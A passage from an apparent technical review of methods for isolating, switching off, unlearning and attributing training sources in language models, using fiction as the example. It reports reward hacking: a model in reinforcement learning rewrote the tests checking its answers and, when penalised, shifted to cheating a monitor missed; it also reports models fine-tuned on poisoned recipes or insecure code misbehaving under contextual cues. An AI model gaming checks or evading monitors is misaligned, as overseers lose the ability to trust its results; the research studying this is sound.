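Several things make the trend look better than it is. A compute ratio compares each model with an ordinary model of the same size, but Roland and colleagues acknowledge that in absolute terms the larger models were still better than smaller ones at the subjects they were supposed to lack. The relearning sample stayed at half a million tokens while the training text grew a hundredfold, so the test became relatively weaker. The two largest sizes had only one run each. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's virology result with the module on jumped above the trend, which the researchers trace to a change in how they added up gradients within each step.

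### Missing labels and absorption

GRAM also handles missing labels better than adapters do. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from a random half of the training text and trained models of 400 million parameters. Filtering and the adapter method had to treat unlabelled text as core text, so their shared weights learned from half of the restricted papers. For unlabelled text, GRAM turned on the core and every module and updated them all. With the modules off, its compute ratio on the restricted subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both other methods. On core text, its ratio was 0.96, slightly below the 0.99 for filtering.

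This is surprising, because nothing stopped the core from learning virology from the unlabelled papers. The proposed explanation is *absorption*, which Cloud and colleagues describe in three steps. In the case of fiction, the fiction module first learns features from labelled novels that help to predict fiction. When the model then trains on an unlabelled novel, the module is active and already predicts much of what is peculiar to novels. This leaves little error for the core to correct, so most of the new learning also goes into the module.

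DEMix cannot benefit from this because only one expert per layer is active at a time. An unlabelled novel would go to the non-fiction expert, which would have to learn it alone. In the test with forest stories, DEMix failed to remove the stories whenever any labels were missing.

An experiment on a single word gives some direct support. Cloud and colleagues trained a model so that, whenever the next token was "California", the update could reach only one of the numbers in its internal vectors. Afterwards, that number was also closely associated with Oregon, Texas, Florida and Sacramento, none of which they had steered there. Shilov and colleagues measured gradients with no masks in place, and found that Spanish text produced much larger relative updates in the Spanish parameters than in the others. But the other parameters received updates of similar size from both languages. Leakage was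 still low, so the size of an update must be an incomplete guide to what the model learns from it.

Absorption would be valuable for fiction because its labels are never complete. However, the experiments removed labels at random, whereas a genre classifier is most likely to miss novels that resemble non-fiction, such as *A Journal of the Plague Year*, a historical novel written as a memoir. A module trained on obvious fiction would also help least with these novels, so more of their content would go into the core. Roland and colleagues list errors of this kind as an open question. A novel wrongly labelled as non-fiction would be worse, because GRAM would usually train the core on it with the fiction module off, so the module couldn't absorb it.

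### Separate neurons for every document

In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) rely on a similar effect without blocking gradients. To keep memorised text separate from general ability, their earlier work gave repeated passages their own neurons, called memorization sinks. The new design assigns the sinks to sources, which can be as small as one encyclopaedia article.

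Each feedforward layer has 500 backbone neurons that are always active and a pool of 8,000 sink neurons. A random number generator seeded with an article's title picks 100 sinks for that article. Whenever the model trains on the article, those sinks and the backbone are active and learn. Two articles share 1.25 sinks on average (100 × 100/8,000), so one pool can serve millions of articles without a module for each.

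The separation comes from interference between updates. Suppose only one article gives the birthplace of a minor poet. The backbone and the article's sinks both receive updates that teach this fact. But the backbone also receives updates from every other article, which tend to overwrite it, while each sink is active for only about one article in 80. The sinks therefore learn the fact sooner. Once they predict it well, training no longer pushes the backbone to learn it, and any trace of it there fades. A fact that appears in many articles stays in the backbone because those articles keep reinforcing it.

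Ghosal and colleagues trained a model of 1 billion parameters on about 6 million Wikipedia articles and measured its knowledge with a truth ratio:

truth ratio = (probability of the correct answer) / (average probability of several plausible wrong answers),

with each probability adjusted for the length of the answer. A ratio above 1 counts as knowing the fact. To switch an article off, they activated the sinks of the most similar article in place of its own. The ratio then collapsed for facts that a retrained model could not predict. It held steady for facts that other articles also contained, and for facts that the retrained model could infer. Two unlearning methods that adjust a finished model damaged related facts about as fast as the target facts.

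Their test with the seven Harry Potter books comes closest, of these experiments, to switching off real fiction. The researchers mixed the books with web text, sorted the web text into 5,000 clusters, and gave each cluster its own sinks and the books, as a set, theirs. They also trained a reference model without the books. With the books' sinks off, the first model matched the reference on loss, on questions about the stories, in a relearning test and in a search for prompts that would force out the original text. An ordinary model that was made to unlearn the books after training lost the effect within ten steps of fine-tuning. Given the opening words of the first novel, the model mentioned Hogwarts and Madame Maxime with the books' sinks on, and went on to describe a city council meeting with them off.

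The design did not measurably reduce the model's general ability. The model averaged 56.0 per cent across four standard tests, against 55.5 for an ordinary model of the same size. But seven books by one author are a very different source from fiction as a whole. If every novel had its own sinks, features that novels share, such as how they handle dialogue, would recur across thousands of sources and end up in the backbone. Turning off all the novels' sinks would then remove their plots and names but leave the style. That might suit the first editor, but it wouldn't satisfy a licence that covers the novels as a whole.

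Giving all fiction one shared set of sinks would address this, but it would weaken the interference argument, which depends on each sink being active for a small fraction of the text. Fiction sinks would be active for every novel. GRAM offers more direct control, because a developer can lower auxiliary spread to keep fiction's updates out of the core. Ghosal and colleagues also note that the method can't yet handle requests that don't match a source defined before training. Switching off only detective novels, for example, would require giving them their own sinks from the start.

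### Fiction as a larger source

GRAM's four real subjects each had a much smaller share of the training text than creative writing had in Wettig and colleagues' web corpus. A developer who adds collections of books could have far more fiction than that corpus. At an auxiliary spread of 0.5, the core would learn from half of the fiction batches, or about 1.9 billion of the corpus's 3.8 billion tokens of creative writing. The active fiction module should absorb much of what is specific to novels, but nobody has measured how much would remain in the core at this scale.

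A source can be separated even when it accounts for a large share of the training data. Spanish made up about 60 per cent of the tokens in the bilingual experiment and could still be removed almost completely. Separation is harder when a source is both large and similar to the rest of the data. A fiction module would need enough neurons to learn from billions of tokens, and GRAM's modules had only a tenth as many as the core. If the developer kept fiction out of the core, the core would lose a large supply of ordinary English, although this might not matter much with plenty of non-fiction available.

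Roland and colleagues also say they do not know whether post-training would strengthen or weaken the separation. If a developer trained a GRAM model as an assistant with the fiction module on and all weights trainable, the core could pick up habits from the module's outputs. Keeping the module off during this stage would protect the core, but the assistant might follow instructions badly when a user turned it on. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and says it may never do so.

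Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* that gradient routing can work in at least one kind of post-training. They used reinforcement learning to train Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles that it could cheat on by rewriting the test that checked its answers. A monitor caught only one way of cheating, and only a removable adapter learned from the attempts it flagged. Deleting the adapter after training cut cheating of every kind to nearly zero. When the researchers instead penalised flagged attempts, the model switched to a form of cheating that the monitor missed, and used it about 26 per cent of the time. The experiment separated good behaviour from bad, and its starting model had no source modules, so it did not show whether a fiction switch built in pretraining would survive the same training.

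## Labels and later removal in models with shared weights

The methods described so far either keep fiction out of the weights or reserve some weights for it. A developer who does neither can label every training text so that the model learns to tell the sources apart, train a finished model to forget what it learned from novels, or search the model for a part that already handles fiction. These options are easier, but the first two mostly suppress a source instead of removing it, and the best test so far suggests that ordinary models rarely contain a part used for only one source.

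### A label on every text

In *conditional pretraining*, the developer puts a short label, or control code, in front of every training text. A novel begins with "fiction" and a burial register with "non-fiction". The loss is the usual one, except that each prediction can also depend on the label:

L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(next token | label, tokens so far).

The model learns to use the label because the label helps it predict the text. For example, "whispered" is more likely in a text labelled as fiction. After training, the first editor puts "non-fiction" in front of a question about the plague, and the second puts "fiction" in front of a scene. The label can select either fiction or non-fiction, and it needs almost no extra parameters.

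*Steerable by Design* (2026) explains the effect of a label with a corpus that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. Without labels, the model has to infer the source f from the text so far, and its prediction blends the possibilities:

p(next token | text) = Σ_f p(next token | text, f) × p(f | text).

With a label, the model does not have to infer whether the text is fiction, so the second factor drops out. In the first editor's sentence about the carts of 1665, to use invented numbers, "Aldgate" has a probability of 0.60 if the text is fiction and 0.15 if it is not. If the model assigns fiction a probability of 30 per cent, the probability of "Aldgate" is 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.7 × 0.15, or about 0.29. If the editor then pastes in lively dialogue from a diary, the probability of fiction might rise to 80 per cent and that of "Aldgate" to 0.51. Under an ideal "non-fiction" label, the probability of "Aldgate"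 would be 0.15 in both cases.

A label written into the text is part of the context, so a long passage of dialogue could still shift the predictions towards novels. *Steerable by Design* therefore sends its labels through a separate encoder. The main network receives the encoder's output, but words in the prompt cannot overwrite it. The labels are much more specific than genres. They come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activations into many simpler features. When nobody sets the labels, the model predicts them as it generates text.

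Unlike a switch, which excludes a source, a label selects one to imitate. With only fiction and non-fiction, choosing the non-fiction label is equivalent to switching off fiction. With seven sources, a developer who wants to exclude only fiction would have to blend the model's predictions for the other six, much as DEMix does with its experts. That could take six passes through the model for every token.

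*Steerable by Design* builds on work from 2023 by Korbak and colleagues, who labelled pretraining text as good or bad. The essay *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)* describes a way to enforce such labels, using tags that mark where good and bad passages begin and end. The software starts every answer inside a good passage, then gives zero probability to any tag that would end that passage early or begin a bad one. The same rule could stop a model from opening a passage marked as fiction, but the model could still repeat one of Defoe's inventions in a passage marked as non-fiction. According to *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a later project, SafeLM, also put a special token on harmful text to steer what the model generates.

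Developers already train large models with labels, though mostly to make training more efficient. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model with 11 billion active parameters whose training texts each began with a line giving the type of content (such as code, book, paper or web page), the language, the subject and the source. At first the training loss included the model's predictions of this line. The developers later excluded them, assuming the model had learned to use the line. "Book" covers both novels and biographies, so switching off fiction with this scheme would require a finer category.

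Web addresses can also serve as labels, and collecting them takes no extra work. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), a model trained with the full address in front of each page did better on standard tests than one trained with only the site's name. The name tends to indicate a page's format and quality, while the rest of the address tends to indicate its topic. The model's attention was highest on the opening "https://", which contributed nothing to the improvement. The researchers left the label empty at inference. In a model with switchable sources, an empty label would be the natural way to turn every source on.

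It is less clear how much labels in training add beyond telling a finished model which source to use. *MAPLE* (2026) tested this with news from different places, where the right answer to a question can depend on the location. Labels in pretraining gave a "modest but consistent benefit" over labels at inference alone. The paper suggests a similar test for books and web text. Fiction would suit this test well, since "Who lives at 221B Baker Street?" has different answers in a story and a street directory.

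### Author vectors

Demski's proposal in *Dream, Truth, & Good* replaces fixed labels with vectors that the model partly infers. Every text would have a vector for its author and others for details such as its date. The vectors would be trained along with the model to help predict the text. When the author is known, all texts by that author would have to share a vector, and a second network would have to be able to turn that vector into the author's name. When the author is unknown, the model would infer the vector from the text.

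A user could then set the vectors directly instead of hinting at a style in the prompt. The second editor might choose a point halfway between two novelists, or ask for an imaginary writer from 1665. Demski's truthful assistant would be another author in the same space, and training it should not change the other authors.

One reader objected to giving each person a single vector because their own academic papers, blog posts and tweets all differ. Demski replied that the date and other details could capture most of these differences. A fiction switch would still need a separate vector for genre, because an author like Defoe wrote both novels and journalism, sometimes in the same year. The essay reports no experiment, and the same reader doubted whether the method of learning the vectors would work. Even if it did, every author's text would still train the same weights.

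### What a label leaves in the weights

The model still predicts with weights that novels helped to set when the label is "non-fiction". Anyone who can change the label can bring fiction back with one word, so the label only suppresses fiction. A company that hosts the model could prevent users from changing the label, but two lines of research suggest that some fiction would get through anyway.

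*Believe It or Not* (2025) fine-tuned models on invented documents that supported a false claim, and added notices to some of them explaining that the document was false. When asked about these documents directly, the models easily recognised them as untrustworthy. Training on them still made the models more likely to treat the claim as true, and the notices weakened this effect only for egregious claims. Defoe's inventions are mostly plausible, so a label might do little to keep them out of answers about the real plague.

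In another version of the experiment, however, a model explicitly trained to pretend that a document was true did not absorb its claim. On Currie's account of fiction, readers similarly make believe the content of a novel without believing it. A fiction label might work in this way if the model learned to treat it as a signal to pretend. But these experiments fine-tuned models on single claims, and a genre label in pretraining would come with no instruction to pretend.

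The other line of research concerns behaviour that a model learns in one context and is supposed to show only there. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, 80 per cent of them ordinary and 20 per cent for fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient. Earlier work had found that training on bad examples from one narrow area can make a model behave badly in general. This model gave no bad answers to general questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?", but 4.3 per cent of its answers were bad when the question mentioned the maritime industry. When the prompt mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent were bad, compared with none when it mentioned a road trip.

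The effect was larger with computer code. The researchers mixed code containing security flaws with ordinary helpful conversations. On plain questions, GPT-4o gave bad answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time, even when flawed code made up 90 per cent of the mixture. When it was asked to format its answer like code, the rate was 22.3 per cent for a model trained on a mixture with only 20 per cent flawed code. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was 31.2 per cent. In another experiment, the researchers trained the models on flawed code and then on up to 10,000 good conversations. The models could then pass the standard questions yet still behave badly when the prompt contained cues from the code.

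Inoculation prompting is the method closest to labelling. Training prompts include an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, or an excuse for it, so that the model associates the behaviour with that text and behaves well without it. Dubiński and colleagues found that this worked on standard questions, but the behaviour returned when they used the inoculation prompt, harmless prompts of a similar form, or even prompts with the opposite meaning. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) had already noted that "You write insecure code" could bring out general bad behaviour in a model that had not been trained with that prompt. By analogy, an instruction such as "This is not a novel" might make a labelled model more likely to write novelistic prose.

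Dubiński and colleagues got lower rates when the training examples came from the model itself or included written-out reasoning, but neither change eliminated the problem. The research post *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* adds that any regular pattern in the training data, such as a fixed prompt or an unusual format, can lead a model to learn a behaviour only for that context. Genres have many such patterns, including the dialogue, tenses and chapter headings that distinguish novels from encyclopaedias, and a model can use any of them as a cue alongside the label. The first editor's prompts might well contain some of these cues, since a diary from 1665 looks much like a novel written in the form of one.

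These experiments fine-tuned finished models on a few thousand examples of bad behaviour, so they are only indirect evidence about genre labels in pretraining. A model that met the labels on trillions of tokens might follow them more reliably. Tice and colleagues used a special symbol earlier in training, in stories about a virtuous being. When told that it was this being, their model chose fewer misaligned answers than a model trained on unfiltered text. But they had also filtered out most text about AI, which could explain the improvement. The symbol marked the good characters, so the experiment did not test whether labelling stories about bad AI would keep a model from imitating them.

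### Training a finished model to forget

Unlearning starts from a model that has already trained on everything. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, give a general form of the objective, which combines a change that the developer wants with a penalty for changing anything else:

L = (loss on the target texts, with the new answers) + λ × (loss on other texts, with the usual answers).

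For fiction, the target texts might be questions about novels, each paired with the answer "I don't know". The second term covers questions about everything else, and a larger λ protects the rest of the model more strongly. Gradient ascent is a cruder version that uses no new answers and trains the model to have a higher loss on the novels. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is gentler because it makes smaller updates for a text once the model has become much worse at predicting it.

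A widely studied method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), works on the model's internal vectors instead of its answers. Its objective has the same two parts:

L = ‖h(novel) − c·u‖² + α ‖h(other text) − h₀(other text)‖².

Here h is the vector that one chosen layer produces for a token, and h₀ is the vector that the same layer produced in the original model. The direction u is random but fixed, and c and α are constants. The first term trains the layer to turn every token of a novel into the same meaningless vector. The second term keeps the layer's output for other text the same. Later layers therefore receive nothing useful when the model processes a novel. But training changes only a few layers, so whatever the later ones learned from fiction remains in their weights.

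This helps to explain why the effect is easy to reverse. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* reports an experiment in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capability that a model had unlearned with RMU. The original study concluded that unlearning was no more robust than ordinary safety training, and that both mainly hide the model's knowledge. Fine-tuning also quickly restored most of what models had unlearned in Shilov and colleagues' biology experiment and in Roland and colleagues' tests of MaxEnt.

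Newer methods hold up better, but several 2026 papers show that models with good scores can do worse after fine-tuning. *BLADE* (2026) tests its method on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. After forgetting 1 per cent of the questions, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.97 out of 1 on a measure that combines forgetting with how well the model keeps its other knowledge. The best competing method, PDU, scored 0.83, and gradient ascent scored 0.59. However, the paper reports that both BLADE and PDU did worse after one pass of fine-tuning on the forgotten questions. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models treated with gradient ascent, NPO or "I don't know" answers quickly recovered what they had lost. The paper's own method slowed the recovery but did not match retraining.

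*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) reports the most favourable result. It made models forget a tenth of a dataset, fine-tuned them on a random tenth of the forgotten part, and measured how short an opening the models needed to reproduce the rest of an answer. The effect of RMU in its usual form weakened sharply. A version of NPO that updates each weight matrix as a whole, instead of adjusting every weight separately, stayed close to the retrained reference model throughout. A retrained model is the right comparison for a source switch, but the result covers only one small set of questions and one measure.

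*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on harmless text can revive the forgotten material even if the text includes none of it, so a company could undo its own fiction switch by updating the model. Some researchers had proposed preventing this by moving the weights further from their original values. The paper finds that distance alone is a poor guide to whether the removal will last, because random changes and changes that damage the rest of the model also increase the distance. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, most methods change the model's internal vectors mainly along the few directions in which those vectors vary most, and fine-tuning easily reverses such changes. Changes last longer along directions in which the vectors vary less, so the paper's own method concentrates on those.

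A developer might instead try to find the weights that matter for fiction and retrain only those. Chen and colleagues tracked which parts of two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, mattered for a task while the models trained on it. The set of important parts changed a great deal in the attention layers, even for tasks the models could already do well, but was much more stable in the feedforward layers. Weights identified as important before training can therefore stop being the important ones before training ends. The researchers associate attention with skills and feedforward layers with factual knowledge, and they argue that methods that locate and retrain selected weights have looked successful because people mostly test them on facts. If they are right, a fact from fiction, such as a detective's address, would be easier to locate and remove than a skill, such as writing dialogue.

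Unlearning can also harm the non-fiction knowledge that the first editor needs. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes models that learned to give worse answers whenever words from the forgotten texts appeared, even in unrelated questions. A model that had unlearned the Sherlock Holmes stories might give a worse answer to a question about the real Baker Street.

Fiction would be harder to unlearn than the 4,000 questions in TOFU, because creative writing can run to billions of tokens and shares most of its language with the text that the model has to keep. The developer also needs to know when to stop. A model trained without novels would still predict them fairly well, and gradient ascent could easily make the unlearned model worse at fiction than that. Because unlearning changes the weights, a user who wants fiction back needs the original model, unless the developer stores the change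 as a removable adapter.

### Looking for a fiction part in an ordinary mixture of experts

A mixture of experts already has parts that software can turn off, and some of them might happen to serve a single source. In June 2026, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (*How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*) tested this idea on Command A+, an open-weight model from Cohere. The model has 218 billion parameters and 128 experts. Eight experts process each token, along with one that is always active.

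The researchers recorded which experts the model used for three languages and three kinds of task. For each of the six categories, they picked the 16 experts that the model used most heavily compared with other text. They fixed the six groups and the rules for judging them before disabling any experts, so they could not adjust the test to suit the results. Then they disabled each group in every layer and measured how much the loss rose.

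A group of experts had to pass two tests to count as a separate module. Disabling it had to raise the loss on its own category more than disabling 16 random experts did, and the rise on any related category could be at most a third of the rise on its own. The permissive rule applied these tests to the measured values. The strict rule also required the result to hold across the margin of error. The table gives the rises in loss.

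| Group | Own category | Limit set by random experts | Worst effect elsewhere | Permissive rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | Pass | Pass |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | Pass | Fail |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | Fail | Fail |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | Pass | Fail |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | Fail | Fail |
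| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | – | Fail | Fail |

Only Arabic passed both the strict and the permissive rule. Disabling its experts raised the model's perplexity on Arabic from 8.2 to 49. Three groups passed the permissive rule, but small changes in the results could alter that count, since Spanish passed by 0.002 and code failed by 0.009. The Spanish and Arabic groups shared only two experts, yet disabling the Spanish group harmed the model's performance on Arabic. When the researchers repeated the test on a more precise version of the model, Arabic was again the only group to pass the strict rule.

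The apparent effect of disabling experts also depended on how it was measured. Disabling the mathematics experts seemed selective when the researchers measured how well the model predicted correct solutions. But when the model had to solve problems itself, its score fell by 16 percentage points in mathematics and 11 in general reasoning, on tests of only 25 and 80 questions respectively. Disabling the code experts had a large effect on how well the model predicted programming problems, but no detectable effect on a test of 60 programming tasks.

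Salomone and colleagues checked their method on Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, and it found the separate groups of experts for languages and tasks that earlier work had found. The weak separation in Command A+ is therefore unlikely to be a failure of the method. They suggest that Arabic stands out because a router can easily detect its distinct script and vocabulary, whereas mathematics and code share underlying computations. They did not test any genre. English fiction has the same script as English non-fiction and nearly the same vocabulary, so it would probably separate less well than Spanish.

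Even in the Arabic case, disabling the experts did not fully remove the language. A model never trained on Arabic would almost certainly have a perplexity far above 49, so much of what the model learned about Arabic must remain in the other experts and the attention layers. The study included no retrained reference model or relearning test because its purpose was to test whether the experts form modules, not whether disabling them erases anything.

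### Experts that form groups by document

EMO, the model that Wang and colleagues published in May 2026, gets its experts to form groups during pretraining, without any labels for source or subject. It relies on the fact that all the tokens in a document usually concern the same thing. For each document, the software averages the router's probabilities over all the tokens and keeps only the d experts with the highest averages:

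pool = the d experts with the largest values of (1/T) Σ p(expert | token t).

The router then selects eight experts from this pool for every token in the document, and one further expert is always active. Similar documents come to share experts because the router tends to select the same ones for them, so a document about medicine might use one pool and a court report another. The pool size, d, varies at random from 8 to 127 so that the model can later run with groups of any size. The usual penalty for uneven use of experts would push the tokens of one document towards different experts, so Wang and colleagues calculate it over many documents at once.

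The researchers trained EMO on a trillion tokens. It has 14 billion parameters, of which 1 billion are active at a time. With all its experts available, it scored close to an ordinary mixture of experts trained on the same text, with 42.8 against 42.4 on a broad exam and 57.9 against 59.7 on a set of tests that require written answers. When the researchers kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to one subject, EMO lost about 1 percentage point, while the ordinary model lost 10. With an eighth of the experts, EMO lost about 3 points and the ordinary model lost 15. A single example question was enough to choose the right experts.

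The groups mostly follow subject matter. Wang and colleagues sorted tokens from 12,000 documents into 32 clusters by the experts they used, and had an AI model name the clusters. The names include health and wellness, American politics, news reporting, and reviews of films, music, television and books. News reporting and reviews are partly kinds of writing, so the method can pick up genre to some extent, but none of the clusters named in the paper is fiction. This is expected, because the training method rewards whatever makes a document's tokens alike. A novel about whaling might share more experts with a history of whaling than with a novel about a divorce. Wettig and colleagues' automatic clusters of web pages also matched topics much better than formats.

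Fiction may be too broad for a small group of experts to cover. EMO's selected experts did poorly on the exam's "other" category, which collects miscellaneous subjects, and scored below smaller models trained from scratch. Novels range over at least as many subjects. A developer could run a sample of novels through EMO and disable the experts it uses most, but EMO would probably use those experts for a good deal of history and biography too.

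A model can also be trained this way only late in its training. Wang and colleagues took an ordinary mixture of experts and used their method for just the last 50 billion tokens. When the model ran with a quarter of its experts, its exam score fell from 42.3 to 38.8. This was a much smaller drop than the untreated model's, but larger than EMO's, which fell from 42.8 to 41.4.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a product for children could disable the experts associated with gambling or adult content, but they leave this to future work. Their experiments kept the relevant experts and discarded the rest. The results show that a small group of experts is enough for a subject, but they are little evidence of whether the discarded experts had learned it too. There is reason to think some had, because a document can train nearly any expert when d is large. Every document also trains the attention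 layers and the expert that is always active. If those shared parts hold much of what the model learned from novels, disabling a group of experts would leave it in place.

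## Tracing an output to the sources behind it

A user who cannot switch fiction off, or who doubts that the switch worked, may still want to know whether a particular answer came from a novel. Estimating which training texts or sources an output depended on is called *attribution*. The term covers three questions, which can have different answers for the same sentence: which training texts resemble the output, which texts changed its probability, and which part of the model was active while generating it.

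Suppose the editor checking the history of London asks who left records of the plague of 1665. The model's answer is that a saddler who signed himself H. F. stayed in the city and kept a journal. That answer is false, because H. F. is the narrator of Defoe's novel.

### Searching for matching text

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that looks for word-for-word matches between a model's answer and its training text. It works with the OLMo models, whose training data is public. For the version with 32 billion parameters, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, in five steps:

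1. The software finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training text, ignoring any stretch that lies inside a longer match.
2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. This favours long stretches and unusual words.
3. For each stretch it fetches up to ten documents that contain it.
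4. It merges stretches that overlap, and excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that rewards sharing distinctive words with the question and answer.

The search is fast because an index sorts every position in the training text by the tokens that follow it, much as a dictionary sorts words, so all copies of a phrase sit next to each other. Tracing an answer of average length, 458 tokens, took about 4.5 seconds.

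In one example, an OLMo model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, and the tool matched "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The model may not have learned the phrase there, and Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matched documents as causes of the output, or even as evidence for it. The documents are also not always close to the output in subject. When GPT-4o rated their relevance from 0 to 3, the first document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50.

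Merging can also produce a false match. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that two overlapping stretches that each appear in the training text can combine into a highlighted passage that does not appear there as a whole.

Paraphrase is a bigger problem, because changing a few words breaks a long match into short, common ones. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this by renaming the variables in code. On passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace was much worse at ranking the true source than a method that compares sets of small fragments. The matches may also miss the part of an answer that matters. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on a model's moral judgements and found 86 per cent of the matched tokens in the model's reasoning and about 1 per cent in the decision, though the decision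 is also much shorter.

### Estimating which texts changed an answer

To find out whether a text changed an answer, a developer could train the model again without that text. Doing this for billions of texts is impossible, so an influence function estimates the result from the finished model. For a training text z and an answer q, the formula is

influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

- ∇L(q) is the gradient of the loss on the answer.
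- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training text, which determines how the text pushes on the weights.
- H, the Hessian, is a table showing how quickly the gradient of the average training loss changes as the weights move. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the push from one text into the distance the weights would shift if that push disappeared.

A positive result means that leaving the text out would raise the loss on the answer, making the answer less likely. Dividing the result by the number of training texts estimates how much the loss would rise.

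Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradient is (2, 1) for its answer about H. F., (1, 1) for Defoe's novel, and (3, −1) for a history of the plague. Without the Hessian, multiplying each source's gradient by the answer's, entry by entry, and adding the products gives 3 for the novel and 5 for the history. Now suppose the loss on the rest of the training text curves four times as sharply along the first weight as along the second. H⁻¹ then divides the first product by 4, so the novel scores 2/4 + 1 = 1.5 and ranks above the history, which scores 6/4 − 1 = 0.5.

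The Hessian of a model with a billion weights has 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store or invert. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compares three shortcuts. GradSim leaves the Hessian out, as in the first calculation above. TrackStar estimates it from compressed gradients, and K-FAC approximates each layer's part of the Hessian with two much smaller matrices. According to *TiKMiX* (2025), researchers at Anthropic have applied a refined version of K-FAC to models with 50 billion parameters.

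The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers rarely train language models that far. Sindlinger and colleagues note that with the usual mathematical fixes, the formula no longer estimates the effect of leaving a text out of training.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids these approximations by working backwards through every training step to calculate how the final loss would respond to a small change in the weight given to each text. The calculation is exact for small changes, but each answer takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

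### Attribution built into a model

*Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes methods that examine a finished model from methods that put markers into the training process. The markers make attribution more explicit, but the developer has to plan for them before training.

Source-aware training, which Khalifa and colleagues proposed in 2024, teaches a model to cite its pretraining documents. The developer attaches an identifier to each document, and the model learns to associate it with the contents. Further training on questions teaches the model to give an identifier with its answer. For a fiction switch, the identifier could be as simple as "fiction". But the model predicts the citation with the same weights as the answer, so the citation can be wrong just as the answer can. Even a correct citation does not show that the answer would have been different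 without that document.

Modular models can also record which parts they used to produce an output. A model with a datastore can list the passages it retrieved, and FlexOlmo's router shows which experts processed each token. But an active fiction expert may have supplied only the style of an answer, while the facts came from elsewhere.

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model designed to explain its own outputs. Guide Labs says it can trace any group of tokens the model generates to the words of the prompt, to concepts that people can understand, and to training data. The company also reports that the model's average benchmark performance is within about 10 per cent of that of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

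Before training, Guide Labs built a list of 33,732 concepts and used software to label the training text with them. Just before Steerling predicts a token, it splits its internal vector into a part made from these known concepts (k), a part made from further concepts that it found for itself (u), and a remainder (ε). The score of a candidate token y is then

score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y,

where W_y is the set of output weights for that token. If "saddler" has a score of 4.0, for instance, 1.8 might come from known concepts such as epidemics and diaries, 1.9 from the model's own concepts and 0.3 from the remainder. The parts always add up exactly, because the last layer only multiplies and adds. But a concept is not a source. Both Defoe's novel and a burial register would have helped to train the concept of epidemics.

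Steerling finds related training data by a separate search. Guide Labs divided the training text into about 11 billion chunks and used another model to turn each into a vector. A small network converts Steerling's internal vector for a passage into the same form, and the software returns the nearest chunks. The company says this measures similarity, not influence. Elsewhere in the paper, it argues that such a search is meaningful if the similarity reflects the model's own representation, and that this "holds by construction" when the same encoder is used for both search and prediction. Steerling uses two encoders, so the result also depends on how well the small network translates between them.

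In a test that used chunks from the index as queries, the search returned the right chunk among its top ten results 96.8 per cent of the time. This shows that the compressed index works, but not that the chunks returned for a new answer helped produce it.

### One false answer, traced five ways

The table uses invented results to show what each method might return about H. F. if the training text also included a study guide to Defoe's novel and a website that mistook the novel for a real diary.

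| Method | Possible report | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoTrace | The study guide, which contains "a saddler who signed himself H. F." | The novel is in the first person, so its wording doesn't match |
| Influence function | The website, followed by other texts about saddlers | The novel scores low because other texts repeat its claim |
| Source-aware training | The identifier of the novel | The model may have learned from the website that H. F. was real |
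| Active module | The fiction module | The module may have contributed only the narrative style |
| Steerling-8B | The concepts of epidemics and diaries, and passages from Samuel Pepys's diary | Pepys's diary is similar in subject but isn't the source of the claim |

The five reports could all be accurate, since each method measures something different. Retraining the model without fiction would show whether the novel was necessary for the mistake. If the retrained model still presented H. F. as a real person, the website was enough to cause the mistake, and a perfect fiction switch would not have prevented it. None of the methods would reveal that the website's author got the story from Defoe, because that happened before the model was trained.

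### Checking attribution by retraining

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions by removing the relevant training text and checking that the model lost what it had learned. They trained one of their models on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They then took facts that link two names, such as Warsaw and Poland, and trained a second model without the sentences that mentioned both. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the names, unless that name was very common.

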